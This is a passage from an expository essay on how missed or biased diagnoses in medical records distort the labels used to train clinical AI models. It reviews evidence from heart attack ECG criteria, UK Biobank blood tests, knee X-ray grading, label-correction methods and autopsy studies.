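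The researchers' sympathies are a less likely explanation for the criterion's own poor score. A cardiologist who knew neither the outcomes nor the purpose of the study reread the ECGs of 108 patients with occlusions and found that 59 met the criterion, fewer than the 67 one of the advocates had counted. The criterion's sensitivity also stayed between 36 and 44% across six definitions of an occlusion. Milzi and colleagues found their 592 occlusions in data from the MATRIX trials, which were designed to compare treatments, not to test the criterion.

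The angiogram is an imperfect reference standard. It shows the artery at one moment, and a clot can dissolve before the pictures are taken. Meyers and colleagues note that 16 to 19% of proven STEMIs have normal flow by then, so they also count patients with a damaged but open artery as having had an occlusion if a blood test for heart damage, troponin, reaches a very high level. This includes real occlusions that the angiogram missed, but long delays can also raise troponin, so the definition may include some patients because they waited. The angiogram can also show a blocked artery that closed years ago and has nothing to do with today's chest pain.

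Guidelines tell doctors to act at once if a patient without ST elevation has very-high-risk signs, such as chest pain that won't stop, or an unstable heart rhythm or blood pressure. Defenders of the present system therefore argue that the ECG isn't the only way to get urgent treatment. Milzi and colleagues found that 58.1% of patients with occlusions had at least one sign on the European list and 24.1% had one on the American list, so each list would have missed the rest. Only 3.6% of patients with occlusions had the artery opened within two hours, but the trials took place before the current guidelines appeared, so the delays don't show how well doctors follow them today.

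The 2025 American guideline still describes STEMI patients as typically having a completely blocked artery, and non-STEMI patients as perhaps having a partly blocked one. The American College of Cardiology had already warned in a 2022 consensus document that the STEMI criterion misses "a significant minority" of occlusions. So the profession knows about the error, but the diagnosis codes haven't changed, and any model trained on them will learn the old categories.

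### The overdiagnosis objection

A definition that catches more disease also catches more people who don't need the treatment. The EMOttawa Blog, written for Canadian emergency physicians, acknowledges that the criterion misses many occlusions but advises against activating the catheter laboratory for every suspected one. Between 15 and 35% of activations already lead to an angiogram that shows no responsible blockage. The procedure can cause bleeding, kidney injury or a torn artery, and each night-time activation brings in a whole team.

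*DIagnostic accuracy oF electrocardiogram for acute coronary OCClUsion resuLTing in myocardial infarction* (Aslanger, Yıldırımtürk and colleagues, 2020) reports a Turkish study of 3,000 people. Cardiologists reread the ECGs of 1,000 non-STEMI patients without knowing the patients' outcomes, and reclassified 282 as probable occlusions. Of the 279 with enough data to judge, 170 had an occlusion, so about four in ten were false alarms. Another 179 patients whom the cardiologists had left as non-STEMI also had occlusions. The cardiologists using the new approach found about half of the occlusions that the STEMI criterion had missed.

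The more important question is whether finding these patients sooner helps them, and the same study leaves that unclear. Patients with a classic STEMI who had the artery opened within two hours had about half the long-term death rate of those who waited longer. Among the reclassified patients, early treatment made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Among patients whose ECG did not suggest an occlusion, early treatment was associated with nearly three times the death rate. Doctors chose whom to treat early and may have hurried the sickest patients, so the treatment may not have caused those deaths, but the finding is still a reason not to treat everybody immediately.

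The two sides partly disagree about what the label should record. The criterion clearly produces wrong labels if they are meant to record a blocked artery. But if the label should identify patients who benefit from immediate treatment, the angiogram is only a proxy too, and the correct label for a subtle occlusion depends on a treatment trial. Angiograms have provided much better evidence about which arteries are blocked than about which patients benefit.

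### ECG models trained on a different answer

A model that reproduced the STEMI criterion perfectly would do exactly as well against angiograms as the criterion does, so the criterion's performance can help estimate how much accuracy is lost by training on STEMI labels. The main competitor is Queen of Hearts, a neural network developed by the New York company Powerful Medical, which reads an ECG and estimates the chance of an occlusion. *PMcardio‐Assisted ECG Interpretation in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that the network's developers used 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients.

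Three tests have compared the model with the criterion or with normal care. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review, reports the developers' original test, which also included ECG specialists. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence Electrocardiogram Model* reports a Swedish team's test on the ECGs of consecutive patients with chest pain, which also included the Glasgow algorithm, an established ECG program. Powerful Medical (2025) announced results from three American heart centres.

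| Test | Patients | Found by the model | Found by the criterion | Found by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2,222 | 80.6% | 32.5% | 73.0% (specialists) |
| Swedish emergency departments | 24,511 | 52% | 23% | 32% (Glasgow algorithm) |
| American heart centres | 1,032 | 92% | not reported | 71% (standard triage) |

The model beats every alternative, but its sensitivity ranges from 52 to 92% because the patients differ. The Swedish researchers left out patients whom ambulances had taken straight to the coronary care unit, which probably removed many of the obvious cases. The American sample has the opposite problem, because all 1,032 patients had already triggered the emergency protocol, which leaves out anyone whose occlusion the doctors failed to suspect. This is selective testing again, so the 92% is weak evidence about the patients in dispute. The American results do suggest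 that the model could prevent false alarms, since it cut them from 42 to 8%.

The Swedish results also show that a better label can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, at least when the old criterion produced many of both. Only 467 of the 24,511 patients had an occlusion. Based on the published percentages, the model would have raised about 480 alarms, roughly half of them false. The old criterion would have raised about 630 alarms and found fewer than half as many occlusions as the model.

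None of these tests compared the same network trained on STEMI labels and on angiograms, so part of the gain may come from a better program rather than better labels. It is also unclear how much the model depends on expert opinion. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA sees promise in new AI model for heart attack detection* reports that the model "was trained by" Smith, and McLaren calls this type of system "expert-trained". If some of the training labels came from Smith's readings, the model may miss whatever Smith misses, and only cases judged by angiogram could reveal that.

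Financial ties are easier to trace. Smith and Meyers hold shares in Powerful Medical, according to the conflict-of-interest statement in Frick and colleagues' editorial, and both co-wrote the model's first validation study. Powerful Medical also advertises a €40 million grant under IPCEI, a European scheme that publicly funds industrial projects. Some supporting evidence comes from researchers without such ties. In March, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) publicised a single-centre study in which AI reading of ECGs detected occlusions better than standard pathways in patients without ST elevation. HMP Global Learning Network (2026) lists no funding for the study and no disclosures from the presenter, who said the results needed further validation.

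The largest trial so far, DIFOCCULT-3, enrolled about 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish heart centres and was sponsored by a public hospital in Istanbul. The researchers assigned cardiologists to the old or the new approach, and each patient got the approach used by the team on duty. Teams using the new approach looked for occlusions with the AI model, bedside ultrasound and their own judgment, so any difference between the two approaches cannot be attributed to the model alone.

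Among the 4,089 patients in the trial who had no diagnostic ST elevation, Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, report that the new approach found 63.7% of occlusions, while the guidelines' high-risk signs found 7.1%. The new approach also wrongly flagged about 20% of patients without an occlusion, compared with about 4% for the high-risk signs. These figures need caution because some percentages in the abstract don't match its counts; 98 of 1,287, for instance, is 7.6%. The counts also imply that well over half of these patients had an occlusion, two to three times the share in the other analyses. Such errors are too small to explain the difference between 64% and 7%, but the exact values may change.

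Finding more occlusions may not save more lives. The main outcome of DIFOCCULT-3 is death or readmission within a year, with results expected in 2026, according to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*. Powerful Medical has publicised early figures that show faster treatment and better short-term outcomes, but in August 2026 Milzi and colleagues still described the value of such models as under evaluation in two randomised trials. In September, before the survival results were available, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Queen of Hearts to detect heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist, according to Powerful Medical (2026).

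### Autism in girls and women

The heart attack labels went wrong because of a written rule, but doctors probably miss autism in girls because the typical patient they have in mind is a boy. Leo Kanner's first description, in 1943, covered eight boys and three girls, and Hans Asperger's, a year later, covered four boys. Clinicians who learned what autism looks like mainly from boys may not recognise it in a girl who hides the same difficulties by copying her classmates.

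*What Is the Male-to-Female Ratio in Autism Spectrum Disorder?* (Loomes, Hull and Mandy, 2017) pooled 54 studies. The ratio was about 4.6 to 1 in studies that counted existing diagnoses and about 3.3 to 1 in studies that screened the general population regardless of diagnosis. If the lower ratio were correct, an autistic girl would be about 29% less likely than an autistic boy to have a diagnosis.

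Screening studies may underestimate how many autistic girls doctors miss, because researchers developed the screening tools largely on boys. *Time trends in the male to female ratio for autism incidence* (Fyfe and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2.7 million people born in Sweden from 1985 onwards. Diagnoses peaked at ages 10 to 14 in males and 15 to 19 in females, and in recent years the ratio had come close to 1 to 1 by age 20. A model trained on Swedish children's labels at age 10 would learn that autism is mostly a male condition, but the same people's labels at age 20 would largely contradict this.

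One explanation is that doctors used to miss girls and now find them late. Another is that the diagnosis has widened, so that some of the young women who receive it today would not have met the earlier standard even with a perfect examination. No blood test or scan can settle the matter, so the only check on a clinician's judgment is a more thorough judgment by other clinicians, who may share the same picture of a typical patient. Late diagnoses are good evidence that the early labels were incomplete, but they don't show how many girls doctors missed.

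### Lung failure that met the definition

Doctors can also miss a disease when the patient meets its definition. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden, severe lung failure, usually triggered by an infection or injury. Patients meet the definition if they have a recent trigger, shadows on both lungs in a chest X-ray, and low oxygen despite breathing support, and if heart failure doesn't fully explain their condition.

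The LUNG SAFE study (Bellani, Laffey and colleagues, 2016) covered 459 intensive care units in 50 countries. The researchers collected the measurements used to define acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), had a computer apply the definition, and separately asked the doctors for their diagnoses. Of 29,144 patients, 3,022 met the definition. Among the ventilated patients the researchers analysed in detail, doctors recognised about 60% of cases at some point, but only 34% when the patient first met the definition. They recognised 79% of severe cases but only 51% of mild ones, a pattern that a model trained on their diagnoses could learn.

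Of these cases, this is the easiest for a developer to fix, if the records contain the measurements. The developer can ignore the doctors' diagnosis and apply the definition to the stored oxygen levels and X-rays. The new labels will also contain errors, because doctors often disagree about the X-rays and some patients who meet the definition don't have the disease. Thille and colleagues (2013) examined the lungs of 356 patients who had met the definition and died, and found the characteristic lung damage in 45%, so some of the doctors who did not diagnose ARDS may have been right to hesitate.

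### Skin disease on dark skin

Dermatologists' blind spots often start with the textbooks and photo collections they learn from, which contain relatively few pictures of dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and some diseases look different on it. Many AI training sets take their labels from dermatologists who look only at the photograph.

A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the skin under a microscope, gives a diagnosis that doesn't depend on how the photograph looks. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three models on 656 photographs with biopsy results. It measured how often each model ranked a random malignant case above a random benign one, which a coin toss would do 50% of the time. The models did so 64, 61 and 72% of the time on light skin, and 55, 50 and 57% of the time on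 dark skin. Dermatologists who labeled the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. Further training on biopsy-labeled pictures of varied skin tones closed the models' gap between light and dark skin.

Doctors may lose less accuracy on dark skin than the models do. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. That difference puts patients at a disadvantage, but it is much too small to call a blind spot. Much of the models' larger gap could come from training on too few dark-skinned patients, which would lower their accuracy even if every label were right. Biopsies also can't correct the most complete misses, the growths that no doctor found suspicious enough to cut.

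### How common such errors are

Nobody can use these four cases to estimate how common blind spots are. Blind spots could be rare, or they could be present in every diagnosis that nobody has checked. Researchers studied blocked arteries because some doctors already suspected that the criterion was missing them, and because angiograms happened to be available. There is no list of all the diagnoses that someone could have checked this way, and checks that find the experts were right attract less attention than checks that find serious errors.

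Case records are also biased towards errors that medicine has partly corrected. Somebody had to notice the pattern, name it and find a better test before anyone could write up a case. Errors that the whole profession still makes are therefore missing from the records. To estimate how common they are, researchers have to test people whom no doctor suspected of being ill, as some have done for anaemia and kidney disease.

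## Studies that check diagnoses against an independent measurement

Doctors mostly test people they suspect of being ill, so hospital records contain few tests of anyone else. A research project can avoid this by giving every participant the same test and linking the results to their medical records. Anyone with an abnormal result and no diagnosis may have been missed. The share of people with abnormal results who have a diagnosis is an estimate of how often doctors record the condition, which cannot be worked out from records alone. The check works only if the test does not depend on the judgment of the doctors being checked.

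### Blood tests regardless of suspicion

UK Biobank, a British research project on the diseases of middle and old age, enrolled 502,367 people between 2006 and 2010 and took blood from all of them. Jeong and colleagues studied the 186,449 participants whose family doctors' records went back at least a year before they enrolled. About 175,000 of them had usable results for each of three conditions.

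For diabetes, the researchers used HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over the past few months. For chronic kidney disease, they required two blood markers to show that the kidneys were filtering too slowly. For anaemia, they used haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They then searched each person's records for a diagnosis, a relevant prescription or the person's own report of the condition.

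| Blood result at enrolment | People | No record of the condition | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Kidney disease range | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia range | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

Selective testing explains only part of this, because doctors often had an abnormal result and recorded no diagnosis. Depending on the condition, between 85 and 97% of the people in England and Wales whose condition was unrecorded later had the same kind of blood test through their own doctor. Within a year of a diabetes-range result on such a test, 81% of people had a record of diabetes. The figure was only 37% after a first abnormal kidney result and 38% after a first abnormal haemoglobin result. Among people who had a second low haemoglobin result at least 90 days later and still had no recorded diagnosis, only 24% got one in the following year.

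Whether doctors recorded anaemia also depended on its type. Among anaemic people with unusually small red blood cells, which are typical of iron deficiency, 48% had no record of anaemia at enrolment, and doctors recorded it in 56% of those within five years. Among those with normal-sized cells, 65% had no record, and doctors recorded it in only 27% of those within five years. Anaemia with normal-sized cells therefore looks like a blind spot, because doctors mostly leave this recognisable kind of case out of the records.

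Whether this is a blind spot depends on how many of these people needed a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues warn that an abnormal value is not a diagnosis. Kidney disease counts as chronic only if it lasts, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a haemoglobin level just below the limit needs no diagnosis.

Abnormal values can also return to normal. UK Biobank retested some participants in 2012 and 2013. Among those who still had no recorded diagnosis, 43 of 61 low kidney results were still low, but only 10 of 23 diabetes-range results and 117 of 452 anaemia-range results were still abnormal. These figures may understate how often abnormal values persist, because they exclude people diagnosed in the meantime, who probably had more lasting problems. Even so, the 62% for anaemia is best read as an upper limit on missed disease.

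Clinical judgment about borderline values doesn't explain all the missing diagnoses, though. At enrolment, 52% of people whose haemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the limit had no record of anaemia, although their results were not borderline. Doctors did record severe anaemia more often. Among people with no record at enrolment, they recorded it within five years for 54% of this severe group and 23% of those less than 0.5 g/dL below the limit.

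Jeong and colleagues found that doctors missed anaemia less often in poorer and non-white patients, contrary to what one might expect. Of the cases that were initially unrecorded, doctors recorded 36% within five years in the most deprived fifth of participants, compared with 25% in the least deprived fifth. The figures were 44% for non-white and 30% for white participants. Differences in severity did not account for either gap. Removing the codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease, which are coded as anaemia, reduced the ethnic gap from 14 to 11 percentage points.

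The data can't show why these groups differ. Non-white patients may have seen doctors more often, since people who had a blood test in the year before enrolment were also more likely to be diagnosed later. Whatever the reason, a developer who assumed that doctors underdiagnosed anaemia in non-white patients, and added positive labels only for them, would have widened the difference between the groups.

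### What a model loses by learning from records

Jeong and colleagues also trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Every model used the same inputs, which included each person's age, sex, recent use of health care and recent diagnosis codes, but not the enrolment blood results. One model learned to predict recorded diagnoses, and another to predict abnormal blood results in people without a recorded diagnosis.

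The researchers then took the 10% of unrecorded people each model ranked highest, among participants it had not trained on, and counted how many had abnormal results.

| Cases found per 1,000 people tested | Trained on recorded diagnoses | Trained on blood results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% fewer |
| Kidney disease range | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% fewer |
| Anaemia range | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% fewer |

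Faulty labels explain only part of this difference, because the two models were also trained on different people. The model of recorded diagnoses was trained on everyone, while the model of blood results was trained only on people without a recorded diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues trained a third model on everyone, with a positive label for anyone who had either a recorded diagnosis or an abnormal blood result. The model trained on records alone found 20% fewer people in the diabetes range than this third model, 8% fewer in the kidney range and 15% fewer in the anaemia range. These smaller figures are better estimates of the effect of the missing labels.

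The choice of model also matters. With logistic regression, a simpler method, training on blood results brought no benefit for kidney disease until the researchers removed the diagnosis codes from the inputs. The training data included only about 500 people with blood results in the kidney disease range but no recorded diagnosis, probably too few to fit a model with hundreds of extra columns of codes.

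For anaemia, the advantage of the model trained on blood results grew when only clearly abnormal results counted as cases. Compared with that model, the one trained on records found 29% fewer people with haemoglobin below the normal limit and 48% fewer with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL. If the model trained on blood results had merely learned to find borderline values that doctors rightly ignore, its advantage should have shrunk.

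The diabetes results are harder to interpret because almost all of the improvement was among non-white participants. Among non-white people with no record of diabetes, the model trained on blood results chose 74% for testing and found 89% of the diabetes-range results, while the model trained on records chose 26% and found 32%. For both models, only about 3% of the people chosen from this group had such a result. Some of those results may also be misleading, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. A model trained on a measurement will learn its systematic errors, even if the measurement is independent of doctors.

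### When later diagnoses pick the wrong model

Developers often test a model by checking whether the people it flags later receive a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues checked four boosting models for anaemia against both diagnoses and blood results. The table shows how often each model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

| Anaemia model trained on | Ranking of anaemia at enrolment | Ranking of diagnoses within five years |
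|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| Records and blood results combined | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Blood results | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| Diagnoses in the next five years | 62.8% | 69.6% |

The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting existing anaemia, and vice versa. A developer with only the records would have chosen the worst detector. The invented clinic example had a similar result, but these results come from real patients.

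Late recognition is only part of the explanation, because some people developed anaemia after they enrolled. Among people whose first record of anaemia came two to five years after enrolment, only 10% were in the anaemia range at enrolment. A model that predicts later diagnoses may therefore be good at forecasting new disease, which is useful but different from detecting existing disease. For diabetes, the same two models detected existing cases about equally well. Doctors record diabetes quickly and almost completely, so later diagnoses can reasonably substitute for the blood test.

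Testing everyone is expensive, but testing a smaller sample can also help. With logistic regression and a reduced set of inputs, a model trained on recorded diagnoses found 56.8 people with anaemia per 1,000 tested. Training on the blood results of a random tenth of the participants raised this to 66.1, which is more than half of the improvement gained by using everyone's results (73.3).

Using a tenth of the measurements brought no improvement for kidney disease and only about a quarter of the possible improvement for diabetes. Among people with no recorded diagnosis, a tenth of the training data would contain roughly 375 with anaemia but only about 50 with test results in the range for kidney disease. The number of missed cases in a sample of anchor measurements probably matters more than the sample's size.

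### Patients' pain and the grading of knee X-rays

Blood tests can check a diagnosis when the disease can be measured in the blood. Pain can't be measured this way, but patients can report it without a doctor's help. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 American study that used patients' pain reports to examine how radiologists grade knee X-rays.

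Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The cause might be something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading might miss damage inside it. Radiologists grade the X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

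The study used X-rays and pain scores from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score patients reported for each knee and, as a secondary task, the radiologists' readings. They then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data.

Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it (95% confidence interval 3 to 16%). When they adjusted for the network's score instead, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% (33 to 56%). The network's score therefore accounted for 4.7 times as much of the gap as the grade did, but the interval for this ratio is wide (3.2 to 11.8) because the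 grade's share is small and uncertain.

The network received only the X-ray, so its score could reflect a patient's stress only if stress left a trace in the image. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the standard grade leaves out. If they are right, radiologists who apply the grade correctly all miss the same features, much as doctors who apply the STEMI criterion correctly all miss the same blocked arteries. In a simulation that offered knee replacement to patients with severe pain and severe damage, measuring damage with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

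The study does not show that the radiologists' labels were wrong, however. The grade is supposed to record joint damage, so a low grade for a painful knee may be accurate even though it doesn't reflect the pain. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade for only 10%. Grote and Keeling point out that the study assumes a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation, and the study's researchers could not say which features the network used.

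A larger data set shows the same mismatch between pain and X-rays. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 patients of an American health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged 8 out of 10 although the X-rays showed only moderate damage. Black patients made up 54% of that group, compared with about 30% of each of the other two. Patients in that group were less likely to later have a knee replacement than those in the group with the most joint damage, even after adjustment for pain and grade. The study doesn't establish whether the extra pain came from inside the knee. Also, a deep learning model assigned the X-ray grades, so they would still omit any features that the grading scale leaves out.

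### Clues that have nothing to do with the knee

A network can find information in an X-ray that has nothing to do with the patient's joint. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment by Brandon Hill and colleagues on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection that the pain study used. They trained networks to predict whether people avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly successful, though they have no medical basis. The networks could use differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and one could predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. Removing these clues helped only slightly, because the networks found others.

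Such shortcuts are common in medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents shortcut-detection software, cites a case in which scanner identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. A shortcut could also have produced the result on racial differences in pain. If one clinic treated more Black patients and its patients reported more pain, a network that recognised the clinic's machine would appear to explain part of the racial gap without learning anything about knees.

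The pain researchers had tested for site-specific clues before Hill's experiment. They trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, the network's score then explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the standard grade. A network cannot use clues specific to a site that was not in its training data, so such clues could account for some of the original 43% but probably not most of it. The drop to 31% may instead have occurred because each of these networks was trained on fewer patients.

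The relationship between the network's score and pain remained clear, though 18% weaker, after further adjustment for the site, the date of the visit, weight, smoking, drinking and several other characteristics.

The third check, heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network, is less convincing. The bright areas were around the joint, but a plausible heatmap does not show that a network has learned anything about disease. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, Hill's network for refried beans also came with heatmaps, and those were spurious.

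Race is the hardest shortcut to rule out. A network that could recognise a patient's race from the X-ray could predict more pain for Black patients, and its score would automatically shrink the racial gap. The score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, so the network did more than recognise race. But race could still have contributed part of the 43%.

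In another experiment, the researchers removed all Black patients' X-rays from the training data, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its score still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on the same number of X-rays from a racially mixed group explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the standard grade. The difference could come from learning signs of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, or from recognising race. The researchers favoured the first explanation, but the results are consistent with both.

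*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct test, which measures how strongly a model encodes a patient characteristic and checks whether its fairness results change when the strength of that encoding changes. Applied to the knee network, the test could show whether the share of the racial gap that the network explains depends on how easily it can recognise race. The evidence so far supports the claim that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade misses, but this information may explain less than the estimated 43% of the racial gap.

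### Health costs as a measure of need

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined the American program mentioned earlier that used health costs as a measure of need. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. They estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program's developers could improve it by predicting illness instead of cost, using information they already had. Nobody could have corrected the anaemia labels this way, because the medical records lacked the necessary information until somebody took blood from people without a diagnosis.

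The comparison with chronic illnesses is also limited because it counted only the illnesses that doctors had diagnosed. Although a list of diagnoses can show that cost is a poor measure of need, it can't show what the doctors missed.

### Correcting the labels without a measurement

Most hospitals don't have blood results for every patient, so a method that corrects labels using only routine records would be useful. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for diseases that steadily get worse. It relies on how advanced the disease is when doctors find it. If doctors usually find it late in a particular group, they have probably been testing that group too rarely.

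The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between stages nobody observes directly, in this case healthy, early disease and late disease. In each six-month period, a healthy person may become ill and early disease may become late disease, but nobody gets better. Each person also has some chance of being tested. Before the late stage, that chance depends on characteristics such as sex or diabetes.

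The method first fits a model's probabilities to the observed test results. For each undiagnosed person in a group that doctors test less, the fitted model then estimates the chance that doctors would have diagnosed that person if they had tested them as often as the best-monitored patients. The method changes some negative labels to positive according to these chances and trains a new model on the revised labels.

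Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues first tried the method on simulated patients, so they knew who had the condition. When all the assumptions held, the group with too few tests had 34% more cases than an ordinary model predicted, and the correction reduced the excess to about 1%. Three other simulations each broke one of the assumptions.

- When the tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the group still had 20% more cases than the corrected model predicted, compared with 33% for the ordinary model.
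- When the disease progressed faster in that group, the correction went too far, and the group had 10% fewer cases than predicted.
- When some people already had undiagnosed disease at the start of the records, the correction still worked well, and there were only about 1% more cases than predicted.

The correction went too far in the simulation with faster disease because the method's central assumption is that the disease develops equally fast in everyone. Doctors may find a disease late because it develops quickly, and not only because they rarely test for it. The earlier proof that labels cannot reveal shared errors still applies. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues get a definite answer by adding assumptions about the disease, so the answer can be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

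The paper then applies the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. The ordinary model predicted too few cases, especially among people without diabetes, who had 1.55 cases for every one it predicted. Among people with diabetes, the ratio was 1.13. After the correction, the ratio was 1.01 in both groups. However, the cases used for this comparison included those the method itself had added, so a ratio near 1 shows that the new model learned the corrected labels well but can't show that those labels are true. The paper also describes its reference group inconsistently. The text describes patients with diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease, while the printed equation describes patients without them.

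The blood results from Jeong and colleagues allow a rough outside check on the fitted model. The model estimates that doctors test 58% of patients with late-stage kidney disease in any six months. At that rate, they would find 97% of these patients within two years. But Jeong and colleagues followed 628 people who had kidney results in the late-stage range and no record of the disease. After five years, doctors had recorded the disease in only 55% of them.

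The two figures need not match exactly, because some of the 628 people did not have lasting disease and none had a recorded diagnosis to begin with. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the estimate that doctors find late-stage kidney disease quickly. If doctors often don't find it quickly, the corrected labels still leave out many patients.

Correction works better when the recording rates come from a measurement. Jeong and colleagues used the blood results to estimate how likely doctors were to record anaemia in each kind of person, and adjusted the model of recorded diagnoses accordingly. When the model was a logistic regression, the adjustment raised the number of cases found from 56.8 to 74.1 per 1,000 people tested. A model trained directly on the blood results found about as many.

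### Autopsies

An autopsy can reveal diseases that no blood test would detect, and pathologists have long compared autopsy findings with the diagnoses doctors made while the patient was alive. Shojania and colleagues (2003) reviewed 53 collections of autopsies in *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*. In the typical collection, 23.5% of cases had a major diagnostic error, such as a missed cause of death, and 9% had an error that might have affected whether the patient survived.

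Autopsy studies have the selection problem that UK Biobank avoided. Doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, and families can refuse, so autopsied patients are not typical of everyone who dies. Shojania and colleagues estimated that an American hospital that autopsied 5% of its dead, roughly the national average at the time, would find major diagnostic errors in 24.4% of those cases. By extrapolation, they estimated that the rate would be 8.4% if the hospital autopsied everyone who died.

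The selection of deaths for autopsy can also hide errors. When doctors are confident in a wrong diagnosis, they have little reason to request an autopsy, and a blind spot is likely to produce such confidence. Autopsying a random sample of deaths would solve that problem if families agreed, but it would still leave out everyone who survived a missed diagnosis.

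## Studies that check decisions against later outcomes

Researchers can also check diagnoses by following patients after a decision, which doesn't require autopsies or testing everyone. An untreated heart attack, pneumonia or stroke often gets worse, and the patient comes back or dies. If patients whom doctors sent home as healthy come to harm unusually often, some of those decisions were probably wrong.

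### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015 to see whether doctors had tested the right patients for a blocked coronary artery. They left out people aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer, who might not benefit from treatment. The tests were catheterisation, which finds the blockage directly, and stress testing, which monitors the heart while it works hard. Doctors ordered one of these tests after about 3% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a stent or bypass surgery.

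The researchers trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including age, main symptom, past diagnoses and old laboratory results. They then applied the model to patients it had not trained on, but only to pick out groups in which doctors might be making mistakes. They checked what happened to the patients in those groups to decide whether the doctors or the model had been right. A poor model could therefore miss mistakes, but a wrong prediction would not count as a doctor's mistake unless the outcomes supported it.

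For tested patients, the outcome is the result of the test. Testing a group is wasteful if

share of tests that lead to treatment < cost of a test / (value of treatment − cost of treatment)

If a year of life is worth $150,000, a common American threshold, testing broke even when about 12% of tests led to treatment. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost $89,714 per life-year saved on average, which is below the threshold, but $1,352,466 in the lowest-risk fifth. Overall, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost by this standard.

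The outcome in this part of the study depends partly on another expert's decision, because a cardiologist chose whether to treat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that any unnecessary treatment would make the tests look more useful than they were, so the 62% is more likely too low than too high.

### Why predictions cannot replace missing test results

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group, and the model's predictions for the rest are not a reliable substitute for test results. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 appendix, the model predicted that, among patients held out of training, 2,797 untested visits would have led to treatment if the doctors had tested those patients. The tests doctors did perform led to treatment in only 255 visits. If the predictions were right, doctors would be missing 91.6% of heart attacks, which is not plausible.

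The predictions are too high because the model learned only from patients doctors chose to test. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one is pale and sweating. The doctor tests that patient and finds a blockage. The records don't include the patients' appearance, so the model predicts the same high risk for the other patient, whom the doctor had good reason not to test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this explanation with ECGs, which they had left out of the main model because only 29% of patients had one. Doctors were using the ECGs well. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation, the sign that defines a STEMI, were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested and, if tested, 25 points more likely to need treatment. The researchers then trained a second model that also used the ECG tracing. Its predicted risk was lower for about 97.5% of patients,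 and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. Doctors can also see other things that neither model includes, so even the second model's predictions may be too high.

Labeling all untested patients healthy hides missed cases, but labeling them with predictions learned from tested patients adds cases that never existed.

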